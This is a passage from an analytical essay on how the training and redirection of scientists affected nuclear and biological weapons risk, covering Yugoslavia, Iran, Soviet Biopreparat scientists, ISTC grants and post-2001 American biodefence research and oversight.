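Hymans considers bad management the main cause of the Yugoslav programme's failure and foreign ties an aggravating one. He does not claim that Yugoslavia would have built a bomb without Atoms for Peace. The effect of foreign ties is also hard to separate from other events, because Yugoslavia opened its borders to emigration around 1965 and halved the nuclear budget in 1966. Scientists would have left in any case, though perhaps for jobs outside research, such as driving taxis. The programme's early progress also fits Carrigan's account. Its first scientific leaders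 had studied in Paris, Berlin and Leipzig before or during the war and then returned home. A Norwegian who visited in 1952, before most of the aid arrived, was impressed by what they had built.

India had a different experience with the same kind of help. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. India's scientific community was large enough to lose people to the West and still benefit from those who returned, and its nuclear programme was fairly well run. Hymans suspects Yugoslavia was more typical of developing countries, but says that only further case studies could settle this.

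The form of the training probably also affected whether trainees went home. A doctorate earned abroad can lead to a career there, and in 2008, 73.5 percent of the foreign students on temporary visas who earned American doctorates said they intended to stay. Engineers whose own government sends them to learn a particular job are presumably more likely to return to do it. By 2003, according to Carrigan, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. Western governments paid little attention to these trainees because they were watching for unemployed Soviet weapons scientists leaving Russia.

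### Inspections and safety

Training began long before most controls. In the 1950s and 1960s suppliers shipped weapons-grade uranium around the world as fuel for research reactors. In 1956 the Soviet Union agreed to give Yugoslavia a reactor and ownership of its fuel "without strings at all", according to an American memorandum. The United States began refusing nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities in 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which most other exporters belong, adopted the same rule in 1992. Scientists trained in the first years of Atoms for Peace could have worked for two or three decades before such rules applied to their countries.

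Where controls existed, they seem to have had some effect. Miller argues that a country with an energy programme has more to lose from sanctions and has to keep buying from foreign firms, which gives intelligence agencies more chances to see what it is doing. When he was writing, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In the 1970s American pressure blocked or restricted sales of enrichment or plutonium technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

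A government could avoid much of this scrutiny by doing without nuclear energy. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if it bought a large foreign reactor. Iraq turned to uranium enrichment and largely escaped notice. It was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the attempt.

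Inspectors can also account for fuel much more easily than for what people know. Between 1998 and 2006, American officials and laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposed IAEA projects for the risk that they would help a weapons programme. GAO found that in 97 percent of cases the reviewers had only the project's title. Countries could get IAEA help without a full inspection agreement, and India, Israel and Pakistan received it without having joined the NPT. A 1997 GAO review had found that the vast majority of projects did not involve sensitive technology, so most of these gaps probably did no harm.

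Some trainees went on to run international safeguards. Dragoslav Popović, a Yugoslav physicist, worked in Norway from 1952 to 1954 and published a measurement on uranium-235 that the nuclear powers had kept secret. In 1961 he became the IAEA's director of safeguards, and in that post he helped make Yugoslavia one of the first countries to sign an inspection agreement. Another Yugoslav, Slobodan Nakićenović, held the post from 1964 to 1977.

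*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) examines why the United States has helped some rivals to prevent nuclear accidents and unauthorised use but has refused others. Ding argues that simple safety devices need little explanation, but complex ones require engineers to pass on tacit knowledge that may reveal how their own weapons work, so sharing them depends on scientists who already trust one another. In the early 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union in general terms about electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s and did not get it. If Ding is right, the more complex safety measures have to be shared through the same contacts that spread dangerous skills.

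Henry Sokolski, a critic of Atoms for Peace, argues that without it nuclear weapons would have spread less and much later. That may be true of India. But the superpowers were competing for clients, and a country that the United States turned down would often have gotten a Soviet reactor instead. Most countries also accepted inspections in exchange for technical help. Without the training, fewer people might have been able to build a bomb, but inspections would probably have been weaker too.

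### The killing of Iranian scientists

If a weapons programme depends on trained people, removing them should delay it. The main test is Iran, where attackers killed four Iranian scientists with links to nuclear work and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, between January 2010 and January 2012. In November 2020 attackers shot and killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the former head of Iran's weapons effort. Most observers held Israel responsible.

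The earlier killings had no visible effect on enrichment. Iran more than doubled its installed centrifuges between early 2010 and late 2013, and Abbasi was running the country's atomic energy organisation within three months of the attack on him. Any effect on weapon design would be harder to see, because American intelligence had concluded in 2007 that Iran stopped its weapons programme in 2003, so there was no timetable to measure a delay against. The attacks may also have discouraged young scientists from joining, but nobody has measured this.

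Fakhrizadeh's death had a clearer political result. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent and restricting inspections. By April 2021, after sabotage at its main enrichment plant, Iran was enriching to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear scientists and facilities, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that the strikes had killed at least 14 physicists and nuclear engineers, and that losing the whole group would set Iran back by a good number of years. Abbasi was among the dead. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialised in non-proliferation, expected a shorter delay because less qualified substitutes would eventually finish the work. In July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years, but that included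 the damage to the enrichment plants, so it does not show how much of the delay the deaths caused.

In the German departments Waldinger studied, people were harder to replace than buildings, but Iran has thousands of nuclear workers and decades of accumulated experience. The loss of scientists would matter most if the dead included nearly everyone with practical knowledge of weapon design, and outsiders do not know whether they did. After Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, the agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Iran's remaining scientists would not have to produce again.

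## Soviet biological weapons scientists before and after 1991

Redirection means moving people already trained in hazardous work into protective or civilian work, for example by paying a rival's weapons scientists to do such work instead. Western governments tried it on a large scale after the Soviet Union collapsed, because they feared that its scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea. They worried especially about the biologists, because the Soviet Union had hidden many of them in apparently civilian institutes.

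### How biologists joined the weapons programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928, using germs found in nature. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces a second programme to a decision Soviet leaders made between 1969 and 1971. The United States was giving up its own biological weapons at the time, though Soviet officials suspected it of continuing to develop them in secret. The new Soviet programme would use genetic engineering, then at an early stage, to produce microbes better suited to military use.

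Biologists helped to bring this about. Soviet biology was weak, partly because the state had suppressed genetics on ideological grounds until the mid-1960s, and military fields got the most research money. Zilinskas describes biologists playing "the military card" by stressing the military value of genetic engineering so that the state would pay to introduce it. They seem mostly to have wanted to catch up with Western science, unlike Frisch and Peierls, who feared an enemy's bomb.

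The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons allowed research on vaccines and other peaceful uses, and had no inspection system. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian company that made drugs and vaccines. This cover was plausible because much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of agriculture and health. The Defence Ministry had five more facilities. Senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 revealed the programme's full size.

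Estimates of the workforce vary widely. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) gives a figure of 60,000 people, which came from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief from 1988 until 1992. The Federation of American Scientists estimates 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories. Records that could settle the question are still secret. Nearly all the insiders who have talked about the programme came from its civilian side, but Zilinskas considers the military side larger and more important.

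The estimates also depend on which staff they include. Such institutes employed many administrators and technicians who knew little that a foreign government would pay for. In 1999 an official working on redirection in Moscow estimated that up to 5,000 senior scientists posed a serious risk and that another 10,000 people had relevant skills. Together they would make up a quarter of Alibek's total.

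### Weapons and medicine

The Soviet programme developed weapons based on several diseases, including smallpox, anthrax and plague. It also built the world's largest anthrax factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Nobody is known to have used these weapons in war, but in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

There is no comparable record of what the programme did for medicine. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Biopreparat's staff was split roughly evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes. The effects were not evenly split, because an army that plans to use a disease as a weapon needs to protect its own soldiers from it, so some of the medical work made the weapons more usable.

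The best evidence of a public benefit comes from the anti-plague institutes, an older network that controlled disease outbreaks and also took part in weapons research. According to a talk summary from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, the institutes had successes in public health. But secrecy made it hard for their scientists to publish, travel or even talk to colleagues in other Soviet health agencies, and any vaccine or treatment that stayed secret was of little use to the rest of the world.

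Without the civilian biologists, the Soviet Union would probably still have had biological weapons, since the military had been developing them for four decades. But it would have had much more trouble applying genetic engineering to them. Recruiting these biologists also left the country with thousands of people whose most valuable skills were of use to few civilian employers when the funding ran out.

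### Paying the scientists to stay

President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, ordered an end to it and cut the institutes' funding. State funding for science as a whole fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, and by 1999 Russia had about half as many researchers as in Soviet times. Some scientists in the former Soviet republics later recalled earning $7 a month.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began operating under a provisional agreement in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. Teams of scientists proposed civilian projects, and each team had to include at least some weapons researchers. The centre paid tax-free grants directly into participants' own bank accounts, so institute directors did not control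 that money. A sister centre in Ukraine did similar work.

Some of the American money came from the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which the Defense Department ran to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The programme also improved security at former weapons institutes and took apart the factory at Stepnogorsk. The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention paired weapons institutes with American companies in the hope of creating permanent jobs.

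By about 2012 the ISTC had spent more than $860 million on some 2,760 projects with about 74,000 participants, according to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*. Biology and medicine projects received $234 million of this and involved about 10,000 specialists, more than 7,000 of them in Russia. By the end of 2017 the ISTC had paid $569.4 million in research grants to over 76,000 scientists, or about $7,500 each over more than two decades. These sums were small, but they were still a lot of money in Russia in 1993, when the average wage was about $26 a month.

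Help for the biologists came slowly. From 1994 to 1999 the United States allocated about $20 million to redirect them. GAO counted just over 2,200 recipients, including 745 senior scientists, or about 15 percent of the 15,000 people American officials were worried about. In 1997 officials saw Iran and other countries trying harder to recruit from the institutes, and the government later planned to spend $220 million over five years, about half of it on redirection.

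### Did the grants keep scientists from leaving?

The most direct evidence comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005), which used a survey of 602 physicists, chemists and biologists. A Russian polling firm carried out the survey between November 2002 and January 2003. It asked about pay, grants and plans to emigrate, including whether the scientists would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea.

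The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk by Ball, reports that 21 percent of the Russian scientists surveyed would consider working in a rogue state. The share was 12 percent among those who had received Western grants and 25 percent among those who had not, and Ball concluded that the grant programmes worked. Scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the others.

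That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Scientists chose whether to apply, and reviewers chose whom to fund, so the recipients may already have had better contacts in the West and less interest in Iran. The 25 percent figure also combines failed applicants with people who had never applied. A conference version of *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* adds that Russian grants did not reduce the willingness to go. If poverty were the main reason for considering such a move, Russian grants should have reduced that willingness at least a little, although they tended to be small. Contact with Western colleagues may have mattered more than the money, or Western reviewers may have picked a different kind of scientist.

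The sample also missed many of the people who caused the alarm. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) explains that all 20 institutes were "open" ones, outside the weapons complex, and that each had already received some ISTC money. In 2004 the researchers got access to 11 closed biological institutes and collected another 600 interviews. But the institutes insisted that their own employees do the interviewing, so respondents may have known their interviewers. Gerber and Ball left those interviews out of their analysis, though they noted that the answers on professional attitudes looked very similar.

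*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) offers firmer evidence of cause and effect, although it covers basic scientists and not weapons staff. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to tens of thousands of Soviet scientists. To qualify, they needed three papers in leading journals since 1988. A scientist with three recent papers could therefore miss out because one of them was published in 1987. Ganguli compared scientists on either side of this cutoff, who were otherwise much alike.

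Among scientists near the funding cutoff, a grant more than doubled the number of papers they published in the following years. It also raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 by about 40 percentage points, from a base of 50 percent. The effect on staying in science was large outside Moscow but absent in the city, where scientists had other sources of money. The published version, Ganguli (2017), also finds that the grants kept people in science and had long-lasting effects.

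The results for emigration were much less clear. The 2011 paper found no significant effect overall. In Moscow the grants appeared to cut emigration by 32 percentage points, but only about 10 percent of comparable scientists across the former Soviet Union had emigrated, so an effect that large is hard to believe. A further $1,000 for the research teams of the top scientists raised emigration among the team leaders by 5.7 points, perhaps because the money kept them productive enough to get jobs abroad.

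Many scientists left, mostly for the West. Ganguli (2014) cites estimates from the 2000 census that nearly 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers had moved to the United States. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli's study of more than 15,000 Russian scientists, found that those who emigrated were younger and more productive than those who stayed.

### The exodus that did not happen

No large group of Soviet weapons scientists is known to have moved to a hostile state, although Western governments had feared an exodus. Some individuals did help foreign weapons programmes. Internet Scout's summary of a 1999 GAO report mentions scientists who did so while receiving American money. Scientists could also give advice without leaving home.

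American officials told GAO that the programmes' grants had kept Iran and others from getting access to scientists at more than 15 biological institutes. This is plausible, since Iran was recruiting, but the officials were judging their own programmes. GAO warned Congress in March 2000 that the aid's effect on scientists' desire to sell their skills might never be known.

The timing of the grants suggests that most scientists would have stayed away from hostile states without them. The ISTC made its first grants more than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, when salaries had already fallen to almost nothing. By 1999, American grants had reached only about one in seven of the biologists of concern. Some of the others had European, Japanese or private funding, but many must have had no grant at all, and they did not leave for Iran in large numbers either.

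Scientists also had alternatives to working for hostile governments. They could move to America or Israel, go into business, or stay put and grow vegetables until things improved. Many also had scruples about such work. In the 2002–2003 survey, 71 percent agreed that scientists have a duty to serve Russia's interests, and 62 percent thought that doing military work abroad harmed the country. Hostile governments may also have wanted fewer Soviet scientists than Western officials assumed, if Carrigan is right that successful nuclear programmes almost never gave important work to foreigners.

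Scientists who said in the survey that they would consider moving did not necessarily move. If 21 percent of the 15,000 biologists of concern had left for hostile states, about 3,000 people would have gone, and somebody would have noticed. The programmes therefore probably stopped few departures. But preventing even one experienced team from helping Iran could have been worth the cost. The United States allocated $20 million over six years to redirecting biologists, compared with $1.4 billion for defence against biological weapons in 1999 alone.

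By 2000 the grants had also given Western officials some access to more than 30 of the roughly 50 non-military institutes, including places that foreigners could not have entered ten years earlier. Even grants to scientists who had no intention of leaving could help provide this access.

### Grants that kept the institutes alive

Critics thought that some of the outside funding preserved the weapons capability it was supposed to dismantle. The institutes that GAO visited in 1999 had lost up to half their staff, but their directors had let support workers go to keep the senior scientists, which the funding made easier. The same teams stayed together in the same buildings, kept their skills, and could have returned to weapons work if the government had asked.

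GAO raised this risk in 2000, when the United States planned to spend $36 million on joint research into dangerous pathogens. The research was supposed to improve American defences, and American experts would monitor it. But these experts could not stop a participant from later using the results at one of the military institutes, which Russia kept closed to foreigners.

The Energy Department's programme had more basic problems. In 2007 GAO examined 97 projects that had paid about 6,450 people, more than half of whom had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some 972 of them were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. At those institutes, a programme meant to move people out of a hazardous field was helping to bring new people into the field's institutes,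 though most of their work may have been harmless.

Permanent re-employment was also slow. The Energy Department reported that its scheme had created 2,790 long-term private jobs by April 2007, thirteen years after it began, but it based that figure on reports from companies and institutes. One institute reportedly had 350 new jobs, but its officials could account for only 160, most of them part-time. An earlier GAO review had found that one programme spent 63 percent of its money in the United States. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* notes that some of the institutes in the scheme also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power station Russia was building in Iran.

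The evidence of harm is also limited. An institute that recruited young scientists for civilian research was doing roughly what a healthy civilian institute should do. GAO found that the Energy Department paid many of the wrong people, but it did not find that those people went on to make weapons.

Grants could not change Russia's intentions. According to NDU Press (2023), Vladimir Putin denied in 1999 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had ever existed, and Russia has maintained that position. In August 2020 the United States restricted trade with three Russian institutions that it linked to a continuing biological weapons programme. All three belonged to the Defence Ministry, whose laboratories had never taken part in the redirection programmes.

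The programmes wound down over twenty years. The programme for Russia's closed nuclear cities ended in 2006, when its agreement expired. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) never got past its provisional status, which Schweitzer (2012) notes had by then lasted 18 years. President Dmitry Medvedev issued a decree on Russia's withdrawal in August 2010, which Schweitzer reproduces in *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds*. By then the Russian economy had recovered and the state could pay more of its own scientists. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA, 2022) says its biological work in Russia stopped in 2014 after the invasion of Crimea. Russia left the ISTC in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan and began to take on projects around the world.

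The Ukrainian centre kept American support for longer. Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 the Trump administration ordered the United States to withdraw from it and 65 other international organisations. By then the centre was also doing work that had little to do with Soviet weapons scientists. A few months earlier, with European Union money, it had trained medical staff in Azerbaijan to treat victims of chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies.

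## The growth of American biodefence research after 2001

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), 22 people developed anthrax and five died. Until then, the military had done most of the work on biodefence, or protection against biological weapons. Congress now paid universities and civilian agencies to work on it.

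Much of the research money went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that studies infections. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) gives the institute's budgets and grant numbers, and GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) counts laboratories and staff. Laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) handle germs that can cause lethal infections through the air, such as anthrax, and BSL-4 laboratories handle the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola.

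| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| NIAID biodefence budget | $42 million (2001) | $1.66 billion (2005) |
| NIAID biodefence research grants | 95 (2001) | 887 (2005, estimate) |
| State public health BSL-3 laboratories | 69 (2001) | 139 (2003) |
| BSL-3 laboratories on the health department's register | 415 (2004) | 1,362 (2008) |
| Working BSL-4 laboratories | 5 (2000) | 7 (2009) |
| People with clearance on the same register | 8,335 (2004) | 10,365 (2008) |

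The budget figures slightly overstate the change, because NIAID had already paid for some work on anthrax and plague out of its general microbiology funds. The laboratory figures are harder to interpret, because an institution could count one room or a whole suite as a laboratory, and nobody has a national total for 2001. A 1997 rule had required laboratories to register only if they sent or received dangerous pathogens, so when the FBI asked who possessed anthrax, the list it got was probably incomplete.

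Registered laboratories more than tripled in four years, while the number of people with clearance rose by only 24 percent. The number of cleared people is probably the better measure of how much talent arrived, though it includes maintenance and security workers. Universities accounted for the largest share of the increase. The agriculture department had cleared another 4,149 people by early 2009, which would make about 14,500 in total. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives a figure of just over 13,171 for the end of 2012. If that figure covers both departments, as it seems to, the workforce had stopped growing.

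### Vaccines, treatments and stockpiles

Many of the protective products took more than a decade to develop. NIAID made Ebola a priority in 2002, but doctors still had no licensed vaccine or treatment when the disease killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. They were much better equipped for the outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018. In a trial there, about a third of patients given either of two new antibody treatments died, compared with half of those given an older one. NIAID scientists had developed one of the new treatments, and the American government had helped pay for the other. Health workers also vaccinated more than 300,000 people with a vaccine that Canadian government scientists had invented and American agencies had helped develop.

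Smallpox no longer circulates, so companies had little reason to develop a safer vaccine against it without biodefence money. The new vaccine, licensed in 2019, also works against the related disease mpox. Americans received more than a million doses after mpox began spreading in 2022, but the government had let most of its earlier stock expire, and there was not enough vaccine in the first months. Doctors also gave patients tecovirimat, a smallpox drug from the stockpile, but later trials found that it did not make mpox sores heal faster.

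Biodefence programmes also had a mixed record in the COVID-19 pandemic. NIAID scientists and the company Moderna had a vaccine in human trials by March 2020, about two months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Biodefence money had supported research on the related SARS virus, but much of the vaccine technology came from elsewhere. The government had distributed about 85 million protective masks from the national stockpile in the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them, so hospitals ran short when COVID-19 arrived.

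Detection is harder to judge. The extra state laboratories improved the country's ability to test for dangerous germs. A network of air samplers in more than 30 cities has raised alarms over naturally occurring microbes but has never detected an attack, perhaps because there has been none. Anthrax treatments have also sat mostly unused in the stockpile, though they may still have been worth buying as insurance.

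Without the influx, the United States would probably have had no new smallpox vaccine by 2022. Ebola and COVID-19 vaccines would probably still have arrived, though perhaps later, since other governments and companies were working on them. NIAID used a different counterfactual, arguing that the administration was going to spend the money on biodefence anyway and that another agency might not have involved academic scientists.

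### The dispute over diverted effort

In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists published an open letter to the director of NIH. Their organiser was Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University. They complained that biodefence was drawing money, institutions and researchers away from more important work on bacteria. They compared grants awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005:

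- Grants referring to the main potential bioweapons rose from 33 to 497.
- Grants for harmless microbes that scientists use as models fell from 490 to 289, or 41 percent.
- Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457, or 27 percent.

NIAID replied that the second period was eight months shorter than the first. Comparing yearly averages reduces the two falls to about 32 and 16 percent, so the shorter period explains only part of the decline. A stronger objection was that the signatories had looked at grants from only four review panels. Between 2000 and 2004 the number of panels reviewing applications on how bacteria work rose from 21 to 30, so some of the missing grants had probably gone through other panels.

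According to NIAID's own figures, its budget outside biodefence rose from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005. The number of research grants outside biodefence rose from 3,168 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280. But these totals cover everything from malaria to immunology, so basic bacteriology may still have declined. Miller compared the two sets of data for The Scientist in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* and concluded that the picture was unclear. Another 77 scientists who worked at NIH itself joined the criticism.

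The new money evidently did not shrink infectious disease research as a whole, but it may have changed what microbiologists chose to study. NIAID did not deny that some were moving into biodefence, but argued that they would still add to general knowledge of infections. It pointed out that influenza specialists had been well placed to help when SARS appeared.

### What the security rules did to research

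The rules on dangerous pathogens date from a 1995 case in which an Ohio man with links to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post, using a false letterhead. The police recovered the vials unopened. No law had prohibited him from owning the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. After the anthrax letters, Congress required everyone who possessed listed pathogens ("select agents") to register. It also introduced background checks and barred several groups from access, including people with serious criminal convictions.

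Some scientists feared that the rules would drive researchers away from the pathogens the government wanted them to study. Dias and colleagues tested this in 2010 by examining publications on anthrax and Ebola, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium, for comparison. They found that more papers were published after 2002 and more new authors entered the field, although many did not stay. The work also spread to more institutions. Foreign collaboration grew in Ebola research but shrank in some anthrax research.

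The money bought fewer papers, however. Morse reports the number of papers per million dollars of funding:

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 |

A paper on anthrax therefore cost nearly six times as much as before, and one on Ebola more than twice as much. *Klebsiella* papers also became about 50% more expensive, for reasons unrelated to the rules. After adjusting for that increase, the cost per paper rose to roughly 3.7 times its earlier level for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

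Even the remaining increase was not all due to regulation. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps enforce the rules, points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research or for the cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. The budget had also grown so quickly that papers may have lagged behind it, and a programme that aims to produce drugs will publish less than one doing basic science. Still, about 40 percent of researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had used research funds for security upgrades. Even so, 93.4 percent of investigators in a later survey thought the government should regulate these pathogens.

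### More laboratories and more accidents

Oversight did not keep pace with the expansion. GAO found that the health department's programme for inspecting these laboratories had 25 inspectors in 2004 and 28 in 2008, while its budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million. None of the 12 federal agencies that answered a GAO survey knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. There were also no national training standards for the people working in them.

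Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or releases between 2004 and 2010. Most were for releases, which include staff exposures inside the laboratory. None involved theft, and investigators confirmed only one loss, a shipment of a fungus that the FBI concluded a delivery company had accidentally destroyed. But experts told GAO that many minor incidents probably go unreported, and Texas A&M University failed to report staff exposures in 2006.

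CDC also had power failures. While investigating one at its new BSL-4 building in Atlanta, it discovered that construction workers next door had cut an underground cable that grounded the electrical system. Nothing escaped. In 2014 Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported that CDC had stopped shipping its most hazardous biological materials after further lapses. The following year the Defense Department found that, for about a decade, one of its laboratories had been sending out live anthrax that it believed it had killed. These failures caused no known infections.

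GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) argued that more laboratories necessarily mean more risk for the country, because each one has some chance of an accident. Officials in the White House science office disagreed. GAO's reasoning holds if the new laboratories added to the total amount of dangerous work, rather than mainly taking over work from older, less safe buildings. That seems likely, since budgets grew fortyfold.

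So far the harm from accidents has been small compared with the benefits of even one successful vaccine. But the worst possible accident, the escape of a germ that spreads easily between people, is so rare that a few decades without one provide little evidence of how likely it is.

### The suspect inside the defence programme

In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sole culprit in the anthrax attacks. Ivins, a microbiologist, had worked for 28 years at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had helped develop an anthrax vaccine for soldiers and oversaw production of large quantities of spores for research. After the attacks he analysed some of the letters' contents for the FBI, and in 2003 he shared the Defense Department's highest award for civilian employees.

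Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* describes the evidence that prosecutors published in 2010 as extensive but circumstantial. The central evidence was a genetic comparison in which outside laboratories found four mutations in the spores from the letters that matched those in a flask in Ivins's laboratory.

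A National Academies panel reviewed this science. KUNC's *FBI Faulted For Overstating Science In Anthrax Case* (2011) reports that the panel found the scientific evidence alone was not enough to prove Ivins responsible. The panel did not clear him, and the FBI's case also rested on ordinary detective work. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the genetic tests were generally valid but that the FBI had no common framework for them. GAO also criticised gaps in the research on how such mutations arise. It took no position on Ivins's guilt, which some of his former colleagues doubted.

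If the FBI was right, Ivins carried out the worst biological attack in modern American history while working in the country's own biodefence programme. Prosecutors suggested that he feared for the future of his vaccine research, which the attacks then helped to save. The influx of researchers after 2001 cannot explain the case, because he had joined the Army institute two decades earlier. But the case suggests how much harm a single insider could do, and the influx gave more people the same kind of access.

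Background checks would not necessarily have stopped a respected scientist with no criminal record. In 2012, the government therefore introduced stricter rules for the 13 most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must now keep assessing whether staff are suitable after hiring them, and train them every year to report suspicious behaviour.

### The influenza papers

In 2005 American scientists published their reconstruction of the influenza virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918. The US advisory board on biosecurity approved publication and suggested changes to the text, which the journal did not make. The same year, the government added the reconstructed virus to its list of select agents. The research helped scientists understand pandemics, but it also recreated a hazard that had died out.

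A bigger dispute began in 2011, when two teams with American government funding, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu could start spreading through the air between mammals. The board recommended against publishing them in full because somebody might use the details to cause harm. Many scientists and security experts objected to the experiments themselves, which they considered unsafe even if nobody else read about them. Scrip's *US biomedical research chiefs defend 'open' H5N1 data* reports that the heads of NIH and NIAID defended both the funding and the publication. Supporters argued that the results would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature.

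The board changed its mind after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. By then, a decision about publication could do little to reduce the risk of an accident. The National Academies point out that by the time a journal sees a paper, the researchers have usually shared much of their work and have strong career reasons to publish it. Policy therefore moved towards reviewing experiments before they began. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, this time giving accidents as much weight as deliberate misuse. The pause ended in 2017, when the government introduced a new review process.

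### How defence looks from outside

Biodefence researchers grow dangerous germs, test how they spread and study how someone might use them. An outsider may find it hard to tell this work from weapons development. Soviet officials suspected that the American defence programme hid an offensive one, and this suspicion helped keep their own weapons programme going. Alibek of Biopreparat toured four American sites in December 1991 and, by his own account, realised only then that the United States had no biological weapons programme.

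It is hard to know how much this fear mattered, because Soviet generals and scientists could also cite an American threat when they asked for money. But even an insincere accusation is easier to make when the other side's laboratories are large and secret.

Inspections could have increased trust in American biodefence research, but in July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add them to the treaty banning biological weapons. Harris notes that government departments had wanted to limit the agreement's effect on sensitive biodefence work and on the drug industry. The large expansion of biodefence research that began a few months later therefore took place without any international system for checking its purpose. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of making biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories, some of which had received American money to improve safety and detect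 disease.

The research also raised suspicion at home, where some Boston residents opposed a BSL-4 laboratory at Boston University partly because they thought it might do secret weapons work. Greater openness could ease such fears, but it would give attackers more information about weaknesses in the country's defences.

### Oversight since 2025 and the advantage of attack

In 2017 The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* reported GAO's finding that the select agent programme lacked independence, because the two departments that ran it also ran laboratories it inspected. In 2024 the White House announced a broader policy for reviewing dangerous research on pathogens, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

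The day before that date, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful in ways that threaten society. It also ended funding for such research in China and other countries of concern, and allowed the government to bar violators from federal grants for up to five years. The White House was due to produce a new policy within 120 days, but missed the deadline in September. By then, NIH had suspended dozens of studies.

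Later work at the research organisation RAND considered whether defenders can keep up at all. In 2025 Casey Aveggio and colleagues identified five differences between attack and defence in biology. Turner summarises them in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025). Four favour the attacker:

- Germs spread faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines.
- Making a pathogen costs far less than protecting a population from it.
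- An attacker can choose one pathogen, while defenders must prepare for many.
- An attacker can fail repeatedly and try again.

Defenders have better access to money, equipment and knowledge than attackers do. More researchers strengthen this advantage, but some of what they learn eventually reaches attackers.

The list does not show how large each difference is, and attacks have been harder in practice than it might suggest. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and failed. It then turned to nerve gas and killed people on the city's subway in 1995. This fits the point about repeated attempts, but it also shows that a group determined to use biological weapons could not do so successfully.

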